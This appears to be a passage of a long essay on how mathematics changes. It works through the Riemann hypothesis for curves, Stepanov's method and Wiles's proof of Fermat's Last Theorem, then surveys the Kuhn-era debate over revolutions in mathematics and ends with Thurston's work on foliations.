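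Number theorists did not cast the books aside. Hardy was right that the theorem and the fact about zeros are closely tied, and *What is the best approach to counting primes?* (2014) notes that the fact about zeros follows easily from the theorem. He was wrong to infer that a statement equivalent to one about complex functions needs a proof that uses them. Selberg's argument needs very little. *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem* reports that Cornaros and Dimitracopoulos carried it out in a weak fragment of arithmetic.

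Complex analysis remained the main tool, partly because the elementary methods gave less sharp estimates of the error in x/ln x. The lasting gain was a new method, the Selberg sieve, which *The Riemann Hypothesis* credits to the work on the elementary proof. The sieve estimates how many numbers remain after multiples of small primes are removed. Chen Jingrun later used it to prove that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. The elementary proof belongs at degree 3 on the scale of novelty, a new method inside a framework.

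### Counting the solutions of an equation in a finite field

The Riemann hypothesis for curves concerns equations in a number system with finitely many members. The simplest such system, or finite field, is arithmetic modulo a prime, in which one keeps only the remainder after division. Take y² = x³ + x + 1 modulo 7. The squares are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so it is easy to list the solutions:

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
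|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x³ + x + 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| y | 1 or 6 | none | 2 or 5 | none | none | none | none |

The equation has four solutions. Half of the nonzero remainders are squares, and each of these squares has two square roots, so we would expect about seven solutions. In the 1930s Helmut Hasse proved that for a cubic equation of this kind modulo p, the number of solutions differs from p by at most 2√p, which is about 5.3 for p = 7. For a prime near a million, the number of solutions is within about 2,000 of the prime.

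The general statement covers every curve and every finite field. For each prime p and each n there is a field with pⁿ elements. A curve also has a whole number g, its genus, which measures its complexity and is 1 for our cubic. Milne (2015), in *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields*, gives the formula for the number of points on a curve over the field with qⁿ elements:

Nₙ = qⁿ + 1 − (a₁ⁿ + … + a₂g ⁿ), where the sum has 2g terms.

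The count includes points "at infinity", of which our cubic has one. The complex numbers a₁, a₂ and so on depend on the curve but not on n. The Riemann hypothesis for curves is that these numbers all have absolute value √q, which implies that Nₙ differs from qⁿ + 1 by at most 2g√(qⁿ). The name comes from a zeta function built from these counts, whose zeros then all have real part ½, as in Riemann's original conjecture.

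For the cubic above, N₁ = 5, so a₁ + a₂ = 7 + 1 − 5 = 3. The product a₁a₂ is always q, here 7, so the two numbers are (3 ± √−19)/2. Each has absolute value √7, as the hypothesis requires. They also give the count in the field with 49 elements, which is 49 + 1 − (3² − 2 × 7) = 55.

### Weil's foundations and Grothendieck's rising sea

André Weil announced a proof for all curves in a three-page note in 1940, while he was in a French military prison for failing to report for duty. He said the proof relied on improvised calculations and that he would not have published it so early in peacetime. A year later he had a more geometric argument. It uses the fact that a point has coordinates in the field exactly when raising them to the power q leaves them unchanged. Weil considered two curves on the surface formed by all pairs of points of the original curve. The first consists of the pairs (P, P).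 The second consists of the pairs whose second point is obtained by raising the coordinates of the first point, P, to the power q. These two curves meet once for each solution in the field.

Italian geometers had an inequality for such intersections. Each curve on the surface has a "defect", which is 2g for the curve of pairs (P, P) and 2gq for the other curve. By this inequality, the number of meeting points differs from q + 1 by at most the square root of the product of the defects, which is √(2g × 2gq) = 2g√q, the bound required. But the Italians had proved their inequality for complex numbers, and Weil saw that using their methods over finite fields meant redoing the foundations of algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations.

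Weil did so in a book he completed in 1944, where he built shapes from overlapping pieces instead of requiring each shape to sit inside a standard space. Milne describes this as a break with the past, and Oscar Zariski, reviewing the book, doubted that earlier geometers would recognise it as their own work. Geometers used Weil's framework for about fifteen years, then replaced it with schemes, the far more general objects that Alexander Grothendieck introduced. So algebraic geometers changed frameworks twice within a generation (degree 5 both times), and Weil made the earlier change to solve a particular problem.

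Grothendieck was trying to prove Weil's conjectures of 1949, which extend the statement about curves to equations in any number of variables. Weil had noticed that the formula for Nₙ resembles one in topology that uses a map's effect on the holes in a space to count the points it leaves fixed. A finite set of points has no holes in the usual sense, so Grothendieck and his colleagues constructed étale cohomology, which supplies a substitute. Pierre Deligne used it in 1973 to prove the last of the conjectures, the higher-dimensional Riemann hypothesis. Grothendieck had hoped to base the proof on the unproved "standard conjectures", but Deligne instead adapted a technique from work on modular forms.

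Grothendieck compared the unknown thing to a stretch of hard ground that resists penetration. In the English version on nLab, "the sea advances insensibly in silence" until it surrounds the ground. The image describes his way of working, which was to develop the general theory until the problem was no longer difficult. MacTutor's *The Grothendieck Mystery* quotes another comparison, between mathematicians who build houses and those who improve a house they inherited.

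In 1986 Jean-Pierre Serre wrote to Grothendieck to ask why he had largely stopped doing mathematics, and whether there was a deeper reason than tiredness. *The Big Questions* (2014) quotes the letter and concedes that Grothendieck's approach may have had limits. But Cook, in *Problem solvers and theory builders*, quotes the claim in *Mathematics without Apologies* that everything Grothendieck built addressed specific problems with ancient roots, a description that fits the Weil conjectures well.

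### Stepanov's short proof

In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved the Riemann hypothesis for curves of the form y² = g(x), where g is a polynomial, using little more than polynomials and linear equations. His method relies on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counted with multiplicity. A polynomial vanishes to order m at u if (X − u)^m divides it, and u then counts as m roots. So if a nonzero polynomial of degree at most D vanishes to order m at each of N numbers, then N ≤ D/m. The hard part is finding such a polynomial without knowing the N numbers.

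Suppose g is a cubic and q is the prime 1,000,003. Let N be the number of x for which g(x) is a nonzero square. We expect about 500,000 of them. Every such x satisfies two equations:

- x^q = x, which holds for every member of the field;
- g(x)^((q−1)/2) = 1, which is Euler's test for a nonzero square.

Euler's test alone gives the polynomial g(X)^((q−1)/2) − 1. Its degree, about 1.5 million, is useless as a bound because the field has only about a million members. *The Weil bounds* (Kopparty, 2013) explains how to use both equations.

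1. Look for a polynomial of the form R(X) = P(X, X^q) + g(X)^((q−1)/2) · Q(X, X^q), where P and Q have unknown coefficients. Allow powers of the first variable from 0 to 499,999 and powers of the second from 0 to 502. That makes 2 × 500,000 × 503 = 503,000,000 unknown coefficients.
2. Check that R cannot be zero by accident. With these limits, the expressions that the coefficients multiply all have different degrees, so nothing can cancel the one of highest degree. R is therefore nonzero unless every coefficient is zero.
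3. Make R vanish at the N numbers. The two equations above turn R(x) into P(x, x) + Q(x, x) at each of them. It is enough to require that P(X, X) + Q(X, X) is the zero polynomial, which takes only about 500,500 linear equations in the coefficients, although R itself has a degree in the hundreds of millions.
4. Do the same for the derivatives of R, so that it vanishes to order m = 1,000. In this field the derivative of X^q is zero, because q = 0, so the derivatives keep nearly the same form and each needs only a few more equations than the last. The total is at most 502,001,500.
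5. Solve the equations. All of them have zero on the right-hand side, and there are fewer equations than unknowns, so a solution exists in which some coefficient is not zero. The resulting R has degree at most 504,001,508, so N ≤ 504,001.

Each of the N numbers gives two values of y, and at most three more solutions have y = 0. The equation therefore has at most 1,008,005 solutions, about 8√q more than q. Counting two values of y for every x gives the obvious bound of 2q.

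A lower bound follows from the upper one. If we multiply g by a number that is not a square, every x that had two solutions now has none, and every x that had none now has two. Together, the old and new equations have exactly 2q solutions, so if neither can have many more than q, neither can have many fewer. In the example modulo 7, y² = 3(x³ + x + 1) has ten solutions and the original equation has four, for a total of 14.

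The constant can be 8 instead of 2 because the same argument works in the larger fields with qⁿ elements, where the error is at most a fixed multiple of √(qⁿ). If a₁ or a₂ had absolute value above √q, its powers would eventually make the error exceed that bound. So neither does, and since their product is q, both have absolute value exactly √q.

Wolfgang Schmidt extended Stepanov's method to all curves, and in 1973 Enrico Bombieri simplified it into a proof that Schoof (2003) presents in four pages. Bombieri replaced polynomials with functions on the curve that become infinite at only one chosen point. Such a function has as many zeros as poles, which replaces the rule relating a polynomial's degree to its number of roots. He counted the available functions with the Riemann–Roch theorem, a nineteenth-century result. Terence Tao's survey *Algebraic combinatorial geometry* (2013) explains that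 the proof counts where the same two curves meet as in Weil's argument, but uses an auxiliary polynomial that vanishes to high order on one curve and is not zero at every point of the other.

Stepanov's proof shows that the problem for curves did not require new foundations. Signs of this had appeared in 1953, when Weil's student Frank Quigley rearranged the 1941 proof to use only an elementary theory of intersections. But people found these simpler arguments when they already knew the theorem was true, which probably made the search easier.

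Weil's and Grothendieck's theories also did much that the short proof could not. Étale cohomology led to the theorem in higher dimensions, and number theorists now routinely use Deligne's results to estimate sums in the study of primes. Emil Artin made a conjecture about his L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. In an email that Milne quotes, Serre recalls that Weil always considered this conjecture as difficult as the Riemann hypothesis. None of the elementary proofs shows that these functions are polynomials for curves over finite fields, and the only known proof uses the larger theory. Weil's work also led to a general theory of abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of the cubic curves above.

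Mathematicians still use Stepanov's method. *Stepanov's method and uniform sumset estimates in arbitrary finite fields* (2026) adapts it to a problem about adding elements of a finite field. *The Riemann Hypothesis for Function Fields over a Finite Field* (2008) speculated that constructing a function that vanishes to high order at the first N primes might be the way to get sharper estimates for ordinary primes, and an early step in the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis descends from Stepanov's argument.

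### Fermat's Last Theorem and an existing conjecture

Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied heavily on modern theory, most of which mathematicians had built for other purposes. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey took a hypothetical solution of aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with n a prime of at least 5, and used it to write down the curve y² = x(x − aⁿ)(x + bⁿ). The right-hand side is zero at 0, aⁿ and −bⁿ, and the gaps between these numbers are aⁿ, bⁿ and cⁿ, all perfect nth powers. Frey suspected that such an unusual curve would violate a conjecture that Yutaka Taniyama, Goro Shimura and André Weil had developed in the 1950s and 1960s.

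The conjecture concerns elliptic curves, which include Frey's curve and the cubic we counted modulo 7. Take another example, y² + y = x³ − x². Modulo 2, 3, 5 and 7 it has 4, 4, 4 and 9 solutions, or 5, 5, 5 and 10 with the point at infinity. Subtracting these totals from p + 1 gives −2, −1, 1 and −2. Now multiply out the infinite product

t(1 − t)²(1 − t²)²(1 − t³)² … × (1 − t¹¹)²(1 − t²²)² … = t − 2t² − t³ + 2t⁴ + t⁵ + 2t⁶ − 2t⁷ + …

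The coefficients of t², t³, t⁵ and t⁷ are the same four numbers, and the match continues for every prime except 11, where the curve needs separate treatment. The product is a modular form, a function of a complex variable with unusually many symmetries. An elliptic curve is modular if some modular form matches its counts in this way, and the conjecture was that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular.

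Serre worked out exactly what was missing from Frey's argument, and Kenneth Ribet proved it in 1986. Every modular form has a level, a whole number that describes its symmetries. The level in the example is 11. Ribet showed that if Frey's curve were modular, there would also be a modular form of the same type with level 2. No such form exists, so Frey's curve cannot be modular. This made Fermat's Last Theorem part of mainstream number theory, because anyone who proved the conjecture, even just for curves like Frey's, would also prove the theorem.

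Wiles's main new method showed that if one object is modular, others must be too. The points of an elliptic curve can be added together, and nine of them satisfy P + P + P = 0. The symmetries of the algebraic numbers permute these nine points, and each symmetry acts as a 2 × 2 matrix modulo 3. Number theorists call this system of matrices a Galois representation. The corresponding points for 9, 27, 81 and so on give matrices that refine this representation, and together these matrices determine whether the curve is modular.

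An existing theorem by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell showed that the matrices modulo 3 come from a modular form in the cases Wiles needed. (Where the argument failed for 3, he used 5 and an auxiliary curve.) He then had to extend this result from 3 to all higher powers of 3. Barry Mazur had shown how to describe all suitable refinements with a single algebraic object, R. A similar object, T, describes the refinements that come from modular forms. Since the modular refinements are among the suitable ones, there is a natural map from R onto T. Wiles found a numerical test for whether R and T are the same. If they are, every suitable refinement is modular, including the one that comes from the curve.

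The proof Wiles presented in 1993 had a gap in the estimate this test required. He and his former student Richard Taylor closed it by studying families of such objects, with extra primes allowed. The published 1995 proof is 129 pages long and assumes many earlier results (Bailey, 2026, *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*). The new method belongs at degree 3, and other number theorists soon extended it to prove the full conjecture about elliptic curves.

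In 2026 the AI model Claude wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which gives a rough idea of how much theory the argument uses. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post by Kevin Buzzard, puts the code at more than 13.4 million lines. The proof follows a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, and Buzzard thinks it tells us essentially nothing new mathematically. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that it proves some intermediate results only for Frey's curves, while the original papers prove them more generally. So the theorem needs somewhat less theory than the literature contains, but the proof is still far longer than Stepanov's few pages. Hardy's mistake is a reason not to conclude that a short proof is impossible.

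### Gowers's defence of problem solving

The usefulness of Grothendieck's theories to Wiles and others helps explain why theory building had more prestige. Gowers wrote *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* partly to answer theorists who regarded combinatorics as a collection of isolated puzzles. He argued that the subject is organised by general principles instead of general theorems. For example, Erdős's random colouring relies on the principle that a random choice often does well when the best examples seem bound to be spread out evenly. A combinatorialist who knows this principle can reconstruct many proofs from a sentence or two.

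He made a similar point about depth. A theorem in algebraic number theory may depend on a long chain of earlier theorems, whereas two results in combinatorics may have no logical connection even though nobody could have found the later one without an idea from the earlier one. Stepanov's method fits this account well, because mathematicians reuse the idea of an auxiliary polynomial with high-order zeros far more widely than the theorem he proved with it. Tao's survey connects this idea with work on how points and lines can meet.

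Gowers also made a forecast about the Ramsey numbers R(k). Erdős had proved the lower bound 2^(k/2), and an equally short argument gives the upper bound 4^k. Gowers had spent many months trying to replace the 4 with something smaller. The known argument uses only the neighbourhoods of a few points. He thought that a better one would have to use the whole network, and that a solution was therefore "almost bound to introduce a major new technique". In 2023 Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe lowered the base to slightly below 4 with a new algorithm for choosing points step by step. They needed a new technique, as Gowers had expected, but the field's definitions and questions stayed the same.

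## 1962 to 1992: the argument over whether mathematics has revolutions

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists add to what their predecessors knew but sometimes discard the basic theory of their field and start again from another. Historians and philosophers spent the next thirty years arguing about whether mathematicians ever do the same. They agreed about most of the history and disagreed mainly about what counts as a revolution and what counts as mathematics.

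### Kuhn's account of scientific change

Kuhn thought that scientists spend most of their time on what he called normal science, in which the scientists in a field use a shared paradigm to solve puzzles that they expect it to solve. An anomaly is a result that does not fit. Scientists can usually account for it with a small adjustment, but if repeated attempts fail, they start to doubt the paradigm itself, which Kuhn called a crisis. Rival theories appear, the community adopts one, and normal science resumes under a new paradigm. According to the historian Ursula Klein, in *Abgesang on Kuhn's "Revolutions"*, Kuhn believed that scientific developments always follow this sequence.

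Nikolantonakis, in *Did we have "Revolutions" in Mathematics?*, lists the standard examples, including one from chemistry. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the loss of a substance called phlogiston. But metals gain weight when they burn, which is odd if they are losing something. Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as the addition of oxygen, and within a generation few chemists still believed in phlogiston.

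Kuhn also held that rival paradigms are "incommensurable", meaning that they have no common measure. Aberdein (2018), in *Redefining Revolutions*, separates this into a claim about concepts and a claim about standards. The first claim is that the concepts of one theory have no exact counterparts in the other. For example, Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", which has no accurate translation into Lavoisier's chemistry because that chemistry has no phlogiston. The second claim is that scientists have no fixed rules for choosing between paradigms, because their standards for a good theory change with the paradigm.

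Mathematics is a hard case for this account because Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is still valid, whereas chemists have abandoned phlogiston. The nineteenth-century mathematician Hermann Hankel wrote that in most sciences each generation tears down what another has built, and that mathematics is the only one in which each generation adds a new storey to the old structure. William Clifford disagreed, and compared Lobachevsky's effect on Euclid to Copernicus's effect on Ptolemy. The historian Michael Crowe, in *Ten Misconceptions about Mathematics and Its History*, objects that astronomers who accepted Copernicus abandoned Ptolemy, whereas Lobachevsky did not refute Euclid.

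Kuhn deliberately avoided the subject. In *What Are Revolutions in Mathematics?*, Sasaki recalls discussing it with Kuhn when he was a graduate student at Princeton in the late 1970s. Sasaki reports that Kuhn then began to express opinions that implied mathematics must have revolutions.

### Crowe's ten laws

Crowe presented ten "laws" about change in mathematics at a workshop in Boston in August 1974 and published them the next year. In paraphrase, they are:

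1. New concepts often emerge against the efforts of the mathematicians who create them.
2. Mathematicians often resist new concepts for a long time, even when the concepts are logically acceptable.
3. They come to tolerate useful concepts that seem to break the rules of logic or rigour.
4. Rigour often arrives late in a field, and its pioneers often did not seek it.
5. Mathematical knowledge has several layers, including a "metaphysics" that mathematicians may not notice they hold.
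6. The fame of its creator strongly affects whether people accept a concept that breaks with tradition.
7. New mathematics often arises in a much wider context than the part that later generations keep.
8. Several people usually discover a new concept independently.
9. Mathematicians have many techniques for getting round apparent contradictions, and so avoid crises.
10. Revolutions never occur in mathematics.

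In *Revolutions in mathematics: an old debate revisited*, Shaposhnikov (2019) finds the tenth law out of place because the other nine take the style of history that Kuhn and others had introduced and apply it to mathematics.

The tenth law depends on two stipulations. The first is that a revolution requires something that existed before, "be it king, constitution, or theory", to be "overthrown and irrevocably discarded". The second is that the word "in" restricts the law to mathematics itself, which Crowe took to exclude its symbols, terminology, philosophy and methods, including its standards of rigour. He allowed that revolutions might happen in these.

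Crowe's claim that revolutions never occur in mathematics depends largely on his stipulations. When mathematicians replaced infinitesimals with limits, for example, they changed their standards of proof, which Crowe placed outside mathematics. They also didn't discard infinitesimals irrevocably, since Robinson later revived them. Excluding rigour, methods and notation leaves mostly proved theorems, and mathematicians have little reason to discard a correctly proved theorem.

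Set theory is a harder case for Crowe. After Russell's paradox, mathematicians permanently abandoned Frege's principle that every condition defines a set. Raymond Wilder, whose proposed laws had inspired Crowe's, held that revolutions do not occur in the "core" of mathematics, but he made an exception for theories that turn out to be contradictory. This exception seems reasonable, but it means the tenth law is not quite true as Crowe wrote it.

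### Dauben's reply from Greek ratios and Cantor

Joseph Dauben, a historian who had studied Cantor, thought Crowe had defined mathematics too narrowly. Dauben counted ways of thinking as part of mathematics, and called a change revolutionary if it broke radically with the accepted ways of thinking and made it impossible to return to them. He compared such changes to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which much of the old order survived on different terms.

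Dauben's earliest example is the Greek discovery of incommensurable lengths, from which Kuhn took the term "incommensurable". Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into both, so that their ratio is a ratio of whole numbers. The diagonal and side of a square are not commensurable. If their ratio were m/n in lowest terms, Pythagoras's theorem would give m² = 2n². Then m would be even, say m = 2k, which gives n² = 2k². So n would be even too, which is impossible if m/n is in lowest terms.

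A theory of ratio that used only whole numbers could not handle such lengths. Euclid's *Elements* contains the replacement, which tradition credits to Eudoxus. Under its definition, a is to b as c is to d if, for all whole numbers m and n, ma compares with nb (greater, equal or less) the same way mc compares with nd. In any square, 5 diagonals are longer than 7 sides, because 2 × 5² = 50 is more than 7² = 49, and 12 diagonals are shorter than 17 sides, because 2 × 12² = 288 is less than 17² = 289. Every such comparison has the same result in a large square and a small one, so the ratio of diagonal to side is the same in both, although no pair of whole numbers expresses it.

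Everything true of whole-number ratios stayed true under the new definition, so the definition belongs at degree 4 on the scale of novelty, which covers new frameworks that contain the old one. Dauben thought the important change was in how mathematicians understood what a number is.

Whether the discovery of incommensurability caused a crisis is a question of fact. Legend has it that Hippasus drowned as a punishment from the gods for making the discovery public. But *Inventing Incommensurability* proposes that incommensurability in the strict sense dates only from the fourth century BC and was probably the work of Theaetetus. If that is right, the general theory followed quite soon after the discovery, leaving little time for a long crisis.

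Dauben's other main example was Cantor. In *Georg Cantor and the Battle for Transfinite Set Theory*, he wrote that Cantor gave mathematical content to the idea of a completed infinity. Kronecker's opposition to Cantor resembles the resistance Kuhn described. But Dauben agreed that Cantor's work did not require anyone to reject earlier analysis, and he thought that new theories in mathematics could not displace old ones. He compared progress to raising the resolution of a microscope, where everything in the old picture is still there but looks different. Crowe also thought that old results survive, so the two disagreed about whether a change that keeps them can be a revolution.

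### Mehrtens on which of Kuhn's concepts to keep

Herbert Mehrtens had a different objection to the tenth law. He pointed out that Crowe never explained what "in mathematics" means, and that nobody can cleanly separate the content of mathematics from its terminology, notation and philosophy. Mathematicians today tend to treat all past mathematics as preparation for their own, and to count only what they still use as mathematics. A historian who does the same will conclude that mathematics never loses anything. Mehrtens agreed that few theories have been overthrown, but argued that many have fallen out of use or changed almost beyond recognition. His example was algebra between the 1830s and the 1930s.

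In *T. S. Kuhn's theories and mathematics* (1976), Mehrtens rejected "revolution" and "crisis" as tools for the historian. He found "revolution" too vague and too full of political associations. He kept Kuhn's concepts for describing a scientific community, which let a historian ask who shared which methods and problems, and how students learned them. By 1992 he was willing to use "revolution" as a metaphor, but warned that it encourages hero worship.

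This division has held up fairly well. Gordan's followers and Noether's were communities with different standard problems, and a historian can describe how the second displaced the first without deciding whether to call that a revolution. Rejecting "crisis" altogether is harder to defend. The history of Russell's paradox looks much like Kuhn's sequence, with an anomaly in 1901, several rival remedies and a new set of axioms in 1908, even if most analysts carried on as before.

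### Lakatos and the formula V − E + F = 2

Crowe and Dauben both assumed that theorems, once proved, remain established. Imre Lakatos had already questioned this in *Proofs and Refutations*, which first appeared in 1963 and 1964. He wrote it as a classroom argument about a formula by Leonhard Euler, with the real history in the footnotes. Euler claimed that V − E + F = 2 for a solid with flat faces, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

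Cauchy's proof, applied to the cube, runs as follows.

1. Remove one face and stretch the remaining surface flat, as if it were made of rubber. This leaves 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw a diagonal across each remaining face. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total is still 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside, in a suitable order. Either one edge and one face disappear, or two edges, one corner and one face, and in both cases the total is unchanged.
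4. Stop at the last triangle, for which 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Putting back the face removed at the start gives 2.

A picture frame can be made of four bars joined at the corners. Each bar has four long faces, which gives F = 16. The front and back faces slope, so the joints are real edges. Each joint has four vertices, which gives V = 16. Four edges run around each joint and four along each bar, so E = 32. Then V − E + F = 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

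The proof fails at the first step, because a frame with one face removed still has a hole through the middle and cannot be stretched flat. Lakatos described several ways mathematicians respond to such a case. "Monster-barring" means redefining "polyhedron" so that the frame is not one. "Exception-barring" means restricting the theorem to a safe class of solids, such as those without dents or holes. Lakatos preferred to find the step that fails and make it a condition of the theorem, which then covers only solids whose surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed.

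The frame also shows that the total depends on how a face is defined. If the front and back are completely flat, the joints there are no longer edges, and each side has a single ring-shaped face. The frame then has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The formula appears to hold only because the ring-shaped faces offset the effect of the hole. Placing a small cube in the middle of a larger cube's top face also creates a ring, and the total is 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Mathematicians eventually required faces without holes and proved that V − E + F = 2 − 2g, where g is the number of holes through the solid. The total, which had seemed constant, could then be used to tell shapes apart.

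Lakatos's account gives one reason why mathematics seems to accumulate without loss. Euler's theorem survived because mathematicians changed the meaning of "polyhedron". Crowe gives an older example. Euclid ended the *Elements* by claiming that only five solids have faces that are all equal regular polygons. But gluing two regular tetrahedra together face to face makes a sixth, with six equal triangles. Crowe thinks Euclid would have kept the theorem and changed the definition of a regular solid to exclude the glued solid, in which three faces meet at some corners and four at others.

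It is less clear how far this generalises. It suits fields whose definitions are still loose, as those for polyhedra were in the early nineteenth century, but nobody has found a counterexample to the proof about the diagonal of a square in over two thousand years. Corfield (2022), in *Thomas Kuhn, Modern Mathematics and the Dynamics of Reason*, adds that Lakatos left out much of the most important history of algebraic topology, the field that grew out of Euler's formula.

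### Kitcher on mathematical practices

Philip Kitcher, in *The Nature of Mathematical Knowledge* (1983), offered a way to describe such changes without deciding whether they are revolutions. His unit of change was a "practice" with five parts: a language, accepted statements, accepted ways of reasoning, questions that people consider important, and general views about proof and what mathematics is for. A field changes when mathematicians alter one or more of these, and a historian can ask whether they had good reasons.

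Invariant theory after 1888 is a convenient test of whether mathematics has revolutions. The accepted statements survived, but mathematicians came to accept existence proofs and no longer considered finding complete lists of invariants an important question. Whether this looks like steady accumulation or a replacement depends on whether one looks only at the accepted statements or at the questions.

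Kitcher also explained why mathematicians have so often accepted things they could not justify. Cardano called complex numbers "sophistic", John Napier called them "nonsense" and Christiaan Huygens "incomprehensible", but most of the mathematicians who used such names kept working with the numbers. Kitcher argued that this was not irrational, because rigour is one value among several and people may reasonably put it off while they can use an unjustified method to answer questions that matter to them. They need rigour when they can no longer tell which results to trust, which is roughly what happened with infinite sums in the 1820s.

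Kitcher doubted that mathematics has sharp breaks of the kind Kuhn described. When two mathematical theories seem to conflict, he argued, mathematicians usually reinterpret one of them instead of rejecting it. After Beltrami, for instance, Euclid's postulates and Lobachevsky's were understood to describe different geometries, so mathematicians could accept both. Chemists could not do the same with the phlogiston and oxygen theories, because both were explanations of combustion.

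### Gillies's two kinds of revolution and Crowe's change of mind

By 1988 Crowe no longer believed that mathematical statements are always correct, and said that Lakatos had first made him doubt it. In 1806 André-Marie Ampère "proved" that a continuous function always has a derivative. Others published further proofs until Weierstrass produced a function that is continuous everywhere but has a derivative nowhere. Ampère's error lasted more than sixty years, although the mathematician René Thom maintained that significant errors are almost always found immediately. In 1935 Maurice Lecat listed nearly 500 errors by more than 300 mathematicians.

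Crowe also pointed out that mathematicians can abandon a theory without finding any error in it. He had written a history of vector analysis and realised that it was also a history of the decline of quaternions, a four-dimensional number system that physicists had once used for similar purposes. He compared such theories to abandoned citadels that nobody ever attacked.

Donald Gillies tried to settle the matter in 1992 as editor of the book *Revolutions in Mathematics*. In a "Russian" revolution, people overthrow the old order and discard it for good. In a "Franco-British" revolution, it survives but loses much of its importance, as the British monarchy did. Gillies claimed that science has both kinds and mathematics only the Franco-British kind. He required a mathematical revolution to change its field profoundly and to leave older parts of it considerably less important. (Aberdein wonders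 why the French Revolution belongs with the British one, since France, like Russia, ended up a republic.)

Applying Crowe's original test and Gillies's to the same changes shows how much of the dispute was about the word:

| Change | Did mathematicians discard part of mathematics for good? (Crowe, 1975) | Did they demote older mathematics? (Gillies, 1992) |
|---|---|---|
| Eudoxus's definition of ratio | No | Yes |
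| Limits in place of infinitesimals | No | Yes |
| Non-Euclidean geometry | No | Partly: Euclid's geometry lost its special status but is still in wide use |
| Abstract algebra in place of Gordan's lists | No | Yes |
| Zermelo's axioms in place of Frege's principle | Yes, unless contradictory theories are exempt | No: they discarded the principle |
| Brouwer's mathematics, if it had won | Yes | No: they would have discarded accepted theorems |

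Caroline Dunmore's chapter in the same book proposes a compromise. She thinks mathematics has an "object level" of concepts, methods, theorems and problems, which only accumulate, and a "meta-level" of beliefs about its nature and aims, where revolutions happen. The philosopher Z. A. Sokuler, whom Shaposhnikov quotes, replies that nobody now solves problems with the Greeks' geometrical algebra, although Dunmore places methods on the object level. The objection is sound, because theorems are the only things on that level that reliably survive.

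In an afterword to Gillies's book, Crowe wrote that people tend to overestimate how cumulative mathematics is, and that whether it has revolutions depends largely on how one defines mathematics and its boundaries. As Aberdein reads him, Crowe was by then open to the possibility that mathematicians sometimes discard part of their subject for good.

### Replies since 1992

Bruce Pourciau argued in 2000 that Crowe and Dauben had never really disagreed, because both denied that mathematics has revolutions of Kuhn's kind. Shaposhnikov reached a similar verdict in his second instalment (2020), that Dauben's term won acceptance but Crowe's view prevailed in substance. Most participants agreed to speak of revolutions but still believed in a core of results that only grows. Leo Corry, for example, separates the "body" of mathematical knowledge, which accumulates, from the "images" people have of it,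 which can change radically. He admits that some things cross the boundary. For instance, whether mathematics can prove its own consistency was a question about mathematics until Gödel answered it with a mathematical theorem.

Pourciau thought that a Kuhnian revolution was possible, and that Brouwer's intuitionism was an attempt at one that failed only through historical accident. John McCleary had instead concluded from the same case that a new outlook has no chance if it requires mathematicians to give up too much. Neither explanation can be tested directly, but the number of familiar theorems that mathematicians would have had to give up favours McCleary's.

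The speed of change is also a question of fact. Kuhn still insisted in later work that the central change in a revolution is fairly sudden. Jeremy Gray's chapter in Gillies's book describes a long, slow revolution in nineteenth-century mathematics with no organised leadership. Mathematicians kept studying what seemed to be the same objects but came to define and analyse them in entirely new ways. Quinn's *A Revolution in Mathematics?* dates a comparable change in methods from about 1890 to 1930, and notes that the old mathematics was mostly correct and needed only "precision upgrades". Limits took most of a century to go from Cauchy's lectures to ordinary teaching, which also supports Gray.

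Corfield notes that all but one chapter in the 1992 book dealt with mathematics before 1900. Aberdein offers a recent case from topology. For decades many specialists believed that certain maps between high-dimensional spheres exist in infinitely many dimensions, and they built a system of further conjectures on this "World Without End Hypothesis". In 2009 Michael Hill, Michael Hopkins and Douglas Ravenel announced a proof that the maps exist in at most six dimensions. The system collapsed, and some results it had seemed to explain became mysterious again.

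Aberdein counts this as a small revolution in which something was lost for good. The topologists did lose an explanation that had guided their research. But the hypothesis was never a theorem, so Crowe could have accepted every detail of the story in 1975 and still kept his tenth law.

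## 1970s to 2026: how mathematicians take up new theory or leave it

Mathematicians can build on a new theory only if enough of them learn it, and correct proofs don't guarantee that they will. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the American geometer William Thurston compares two episodes from his own career. His results on foliations in the 1970s drove other mathematicians out of the subject. A few years later, his ideas about three-dimensional spaces attracted people to that subject.

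### Foliations: strong theorems and an empty field

A foliation divides a space into layers that fit together smoothly, so that any small region looks like a stack of sheets or a bundle of threads. On a larger scale, the layers can behave strangely. For example, when parallel curves wind around the surface of a doughnut, their slope determines whether each one eventually closes up or goes on forever, passing arbitrarily close to every point of the surface.

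Some spaces have no foliation. Curves that cover a sphere, for example, must collide or break off somewhere, as lines of longitude do at the poles. Thurston showed that a closed space (one of finite size with no edge) has a foliation with layers one dimension lower than the space exactly when the higher-dimensional version of Euler's V − E + F is zero. Among the surfaces of solids, only those with exactly one hole, such as a doughnut's, meet this condition.

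Within a couple of years of Thurston's first results, mathematicians were advising each other not to go into foliations because he was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) records that the American Mathematical Society gave him a prize in 1976 for his work on foliations. Graduate students stopped choosing the subject, and Thurston soon moved on.

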